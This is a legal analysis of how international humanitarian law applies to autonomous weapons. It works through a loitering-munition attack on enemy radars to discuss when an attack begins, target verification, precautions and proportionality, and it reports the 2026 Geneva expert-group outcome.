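| ICRC | At eight, for all three | Three | None under its formula, but its example of an indiscriminate activation points to one |
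| Article 36 | Not specified | At least one, depending on the limits | Not specified |

### What states have said

Few states have taken a clear position. The main forum for the subject is the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE). In June 2021, Boulanin and colleagues wrote that the GGE had not yet discussed in detail when an attack begins and ends.

One of the few direct statements on this question comes from a working paper that the United States submitted in March 2019 on implementing IHL in the use of autonomy in weapon systems. The United States pointed out that the rules on targeting apply to attacks, not to firing or activating a weapon as such. A single firing might be only part of an attack, and activating a weapon might not be an attack.

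The American point about firing fits Article 36's view that an attack can include several uses of force. The point about activation conflicts with the proposal that activation always begins an attack, but it may not conflict with the ICRC's formula, under which activation begins an attack only if an engagement follows. The United States may have been thinking of a defensive system that a crew switches on but that never engages a target. In the passage that Boulanin and colleagues quote, it said only what "might" be the case and did not say when an attack begins.

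The GGE chair's summary of the 2020 meetings contains a more indirect hint. According to the chair, states considered that human control or judgement had to be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid. That wording implies that some time passes between the judgement and the attack. If the attack began at activation, a commander who made the judgement just before activating the weapon would always meet the requirement, even if the strike came two days later. The wording therefore makes more sense if "attack" means the strike. But the wording is the chair's, and the delegates were probably thinking more about outdated information than about the definition of an attack.

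Later sources show little agreement. A UNIDIR background paper on how IHL applies to these weapons found that the published views of states and experts were hard to compare and that some rules remained underexamined. In its position paper, the ICRC still reported "divergent views" on what makes up an attack and when it begins and ends.

A legal adviser therefore has no settled state practice to rely on. The safest course is to assume that the attack begins at activation and to assess each foreseeable strike separately. This may be stricter than the adviser's government requires, but it avoids depending on a later starting time or a favourable grouping of the strikes.

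### When the attack ends

When an attack ends is just as unsettled. According to Boulanin and colleagues, if an attack lasts as long as the weapon directly endangers people, it could end when someone deactivates or destroys the weapon, when it runs out of munitions, or when it stops searching. The drone's attack would then end at dusk at the latest. On the trigger view, each attack ends within moments of the strike, even though the drone is still searching for its next target.

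Under the danger test, a weapon that nobody switches off, such as a mine left armed in a field, could make an attack last for decades after the war. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. If they cannot, it wants the weapon to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. These mechanisms would also give the attack a definite end.

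Pauses are harder to classify. Additional Protocol I requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack in some circumstances, so an attack can evidently stop and resume. Boulanin and colleagues note that a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, while resuming a suspended one may not. Suppose an operator puts the drone on standby for ten minutes while a civilian convoy passes, then reactivates it with the same settings. It seems reasonable to call this one suspended attack, although the operator has activated the weapon twice and should still check that the convoy has gone. If the operator also adds supply trucks to the target profile during the pause, it is better to treat what follows as a new attack, because nobody has yet assessed whether the trucks on that road are military.

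## What must be decided before activation and while the weapon is active

No matter when the attack legally begins, most of the decisions required by Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I must be made before activation, because the weapon can then strike without further human action. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from any attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm. If the facts change, somebody must cancel or suspend the attack.

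Suppose an air force wants to weaken an enemy's air defences before a raid. At 06:00 a commander activates ten loitering munitions, which search a 20 km by 20 km area for four hours and dive on radars of one military type. Intelligence officers have counted ten such radars in the area. Nine are in uninhabited countryside, but the tenth is beside a block of flats, and a strike on it would probably kill eight civilians.

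### Who plans and decides

The munitions will pick out the individual radars, but they have no legal duties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), says that IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines".

In the radar mission, the staff officer who draws the search area and sets the target profile plans the attack, and the commander who approves it decides upon it. The engineers who built the munition's library of radar signals years earlier did neither, because they had no particular attack in mind. A specialist who loads a new signal for this morning's mission is much closer to planning. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), is not limited to any rank, so it also applies to a junior operator watching a screen at 08:00.

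In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Aurel Sari (2026), a law professor at Exeter, explains why these people still have a role when a machine selects the target. Sari describes target selection in military doctrine as a process in which staff narrow down a pool of candidates by operational and legal criteria. A munition that matches a signal to a profile performs one late step in that process.

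### Verifying a target nobody has picked out yet

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. "Feasible" means practically possible given all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military.

At 06:00 the commander can check that only the enemy's armed forces use this type of radar and that no civilian radar nearby, such as an airport's, gives a similar signal. The commander also needs to know how weather and decoys affect the munition's sensor, since the enemy may put a false transmitter on a civilian roof. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it.

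Radars are among the easier targets to assess in advance because they are military objectives by nature. A pickup truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it, and a similar truck may be carrying a family away from the fighting. The ICRC therefore wants users to limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike, and thinks attacks on people can hardly ever meet this condition. Even a radar's status can change: if the commander's own troops capture one at 07:00, destroying it no longer brings any military advantage.

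The commander cannot say at 06:00 which radar a given munition will hit. Lawyers disagree about whether verification can be complete without this knowledge.

The ICRC demands that users assess every possible strike in advance, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. If there are too many possibilities to assess, users must narrow the mission until they can assess them all.

Sari argues that the duty to verify a target cannot be completely fulfilled at activation. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and individuating it, which means establishing which particular object is to be struck. Because the duty concerns the object actually selected, it continues until someone or something has identified that object. The proportionality test applies only to attacks on military objectives, so on Sari's account a commander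 cannot finish weighing the harm until the target has been verified.

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that Article 57 prescribes an analysis that must be completed but does not require a human to make these judgements. He thinks autonomous systems may one day do the analysis as well as people, or better. He also points out that states in the Geneva talks had not accepted that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets.

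Jensen is right that Article 57 nowhere says a person must look at each target. But it does address "those who plan or decide", who are people and remain answerable for relying on a machine's analysis. His argument also has little bearing on the radar mission, because the munitions only compare signals with a profile, so only the commander can take the flats into account.

Sari's reading is closer than the ICRC's to the treaty, which refers to verifying the objectives "to be attacked". The ICRC's reading is more useful to a commander at 06:00, who can at least judge that a strike would be lawful if a munition finds a radar in one place and unlawful if it finds one in another. The disagreement matters most after activation. If verification is still under way at 08:00, an operator who can check what a munition has found should do so, and the air force performs its legal duty partly through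 the accuracy of the munition's matching.

### Choosing the means

Under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), planners must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. For the radar beside the flats, the obvious precaution is to program the munitions to ignore any signal within, say, a kilometre of the building. Planners would then expect the mission to destroy nine radars and kill no civilians. The raid's aircraft could fly around the tenth radar, or a pilot could attack it separately with a smaller warhead.

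If one of these options is feasible, the commander must take it, and how many attacks there are matters much less. An option may not be feasible, for example because the munitions cannot locate a signal precisely enough or because a pilot sent against the tenth radar is likely to be shot down. The commander may take that risk to the pilot into account as a military consideration.

The choice also includes weapons that are not autonomous. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a different kind of weapon. If two munitions would be equally effective and only one lets an operator intervene, the rule may require the commander to use that one.

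The same applies to warnings, which Article 57(2)(c) requires for attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit them. Telling the residents at 05:30 to leave the flats might save all eight, but it would probably also alert the radar crews, who could switch off or drive away. That risk may justify a commander in giving no warning. But the fact that the munitions determine when they strike would be a poor excuse if another available weapon would have allowed a warning.

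### Weighing the eight deaths

Now suppose no exclusion zone is possible and the raid has no other route. The commander must then apply the proportionality test under Article 57(2)(a)(iii), and the result can depend on which view of the number of attacks the commander adopts.

| How the commander counts | Expected deaths | Military advantage on the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attack | Eight | Ten radars destroyed |
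| Ten unrelated attacks | Eight in one attack, none in the other nine | One radar destroyed in each |
| Ten attacks that form part of one larger attack | Eight in one attack, none in the other nine | What each radar's loss contributes to the larger attack |

The first row makes the strike near the flats look better than it is. The other nine radars can be destroyed without killing anyone, so destroying them is no reason to accept eight deaths at the tenth. Whatever the commander calls the mission, striking the tenth radar kills eight people and destroys one radar.

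The second row can make the same strike look worse than it is. If the aircraft can get through only when all ten radars are down, the tenth is worth far more than a single radar usually is, though it may be worth very little if destroying nine is enough to open a safe corridor.

The ten states declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, and this case is the best use of their declarations. Under them, the commander may count what destroying the tenth radar contributes to the raid, but they do not define everything a weapon hits between activation and deactivation as one attack. The ICRC accepts this reasoning in a very similar case, where an attacker sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a complex air attack on an air-defence system. The attacker may then judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack.

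A commander who assesses military advantage across the whole mission should assess expected civilian harm the same way. If two civilians lived beside each of the ten radars, no single strike would seem very harmful, but the mission would be expected to kill twenty. And if the raid needed only six radars destroyed, the last four strikes would kill eight people for almost no military advantage.

The objection to averaging the deaths over ten radars rests mainly on the proportionality rule itself, because Article 51(5)(a) gives it little support. That article bans treating separate military objectives as one only in a town or a similar concentration of civilians, and nine of these radars are in empty country. Even if all ten were in one town, munitions that dive on individual radars would not treat the town as one target the way shelling all of it would.

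Suppose the air force has only three munitions, each of which will hit a different radar, with every radar equally likely to be hit. The probability of a strike beside the flats is three in ten, which gives an average of 2.4 deaths. The ICRC's test requires the commander to weigh the full eight deaths instead of this average, because every possible strike must be lawful if it happens. A strike beside the flats differs from an ordinary missile going astray, a risk the law tolerates to some degree, because the munition has done exactly what the commander set it to do.

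None of this sets a number above which civilian deaths are excessive. The law has no fixed ratio of civilian deaths to radars destroyed, and two reasonable commanders could disagree about whether a tenth death would be excessive.

### When families arrive at 08:00

At 08:00 displaced families stop for the day beside one of the nine radars in empty country. A strike there would now probably kill thirty people. The radar is still a military objective, but assume that destroying it is not worth nearly that many lives.

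If the munitions have a communications link and someone reports the camp, Article 57(2)(b) requires the operator or commander to call off the strike, perhaps by sending the munitions a new exclusion zone. If the munitions accept only an order to stop, the commander has to stop every munition that could reach the camp, even if that leaves the raid facing several working radars. On the view that each engagement is a new attack, the commander is still deciding whether to attack this radar at 08:00, so the full duties of verification and weighing apply again, though the families should be spared either way.

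However, a link is of no use unless someone is watching the target area. The duty to cancel arises when the problem "becomes apparent", and the ICRC says that those responsible must keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible. An air force that could have watched the area with a spare reconnaissance drone, but did not, can hardly excuse its failure to cancel by saying that the camp never became apparent.

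Without a link, nobody can cancel the strike, so the legal question is whether the decision made at 06:00 was lawful. If columns of people had been walking along that road since dawn, the commander should have foreseen that some would stop near a radar. In that case, a four-hour search was too long, though a 40-minute search might have been acceptable. If there had been no sign of displacement nearby, the commander may have broken no rule even though thirty people die, because the law judges the decision on what could reasonably be known at the time. The air force would still have to explain why it used munitions without a link if it had munitions with one in stock.

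Many real cases fall in between, because an enemy is likely to jam communications around its air defences. The commander must therefore also decide at 06:00 what a munition will do if it loses contact. If it stops searching, the commander keeps some protection against surprises, but if it keeps searching, the commander should plan the mission as though there were no link.

### What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

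The December 2025 draft used the word "attack" repeatedly without defining it. It proposed that states should limit the scale of an operation, including the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A limit on engagements can be applied without settling how many attacks occur. The radar mission already has all four limits: one type of radar, four hours, 400 square kilometres and ten strikes. The draft gave no figures for judging whether those limits are tight enough. It would require only that those responsible be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately. It also called for timely deactivation or a self-destruction or similar mechanism.

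The GGE adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a revised draft had circulated only the day before. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarises the result for the states preparing the next Review Conference. The agreed elements characterise autonomous weapons, affirm that IHL applies, and require control and human judgement, with measures for exercising both. They also cover risk reduction and accountability.

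In den Bosch's summary did not mention the four limits on scale. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, also reported that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. Part of the December list probably survived, because on the last evening Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters that resembles an item on that list. These accounts don't establish whether the limits on targets, duration, area and engagements remain, so an adviser should not cite the December wording as agreed.

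The characterisation bears on the radar mission. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded the understanding, just before adoption, that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that itself determines which objects to engage within a class, such as one type of radar, but apparently not a weapon that can engage only a specific group its users have picked out, such as a particular formation.

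Türkiye joined the consensus with a reservation. It said that the elements create no new obligations, and that paragraphs using "must" restate existing duties, which bind each state only as far as that state has accepted them. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, also did not accept that these paragraphs reflect customary law. It added that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. The reservation makes the 2026 text weaker evidence against Jensen's argument, although a requirement of human judgement adopted by consensus is still more than he could find in 2020.

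In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but regretted that it did not reflect all the progress made. Austria wanted the Review Conference to order such negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. When the conference met in November, diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) adds that the expert group will continue drafting rules until 2028, and that the conference left it to the group to recommend whether they should be binding. For now, the commander of the radar mission must apply Article 57 or its customary equivalent.

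### Errors to avoid

Passing a legal review does not make a weapon lawful to use on every mission, although people often assume it does. In the review, the state determines whether the weapon can be used lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances. The review does not cover what a commander needs to know about a particular mission, such as whether people live beside the tenth radar. If a software update changes how the munition selects targets, the state needs to review the munition again.

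A commander cannot use proportionality to excuse a doubtful target. Proportionality applies only to harm that is incidental to an attack on a military objective. If the munitions cannot tell the military radar from a civilian weather radar, the commander cannot justify hitting the weather radar by pointing to the value of the raid.

Commanders may also rely too heavily on a self-destruct timer. A timer set for 10:00 keeps a munition from endangering anyone at noon, but it does not protect the people in the flats at 06:10.
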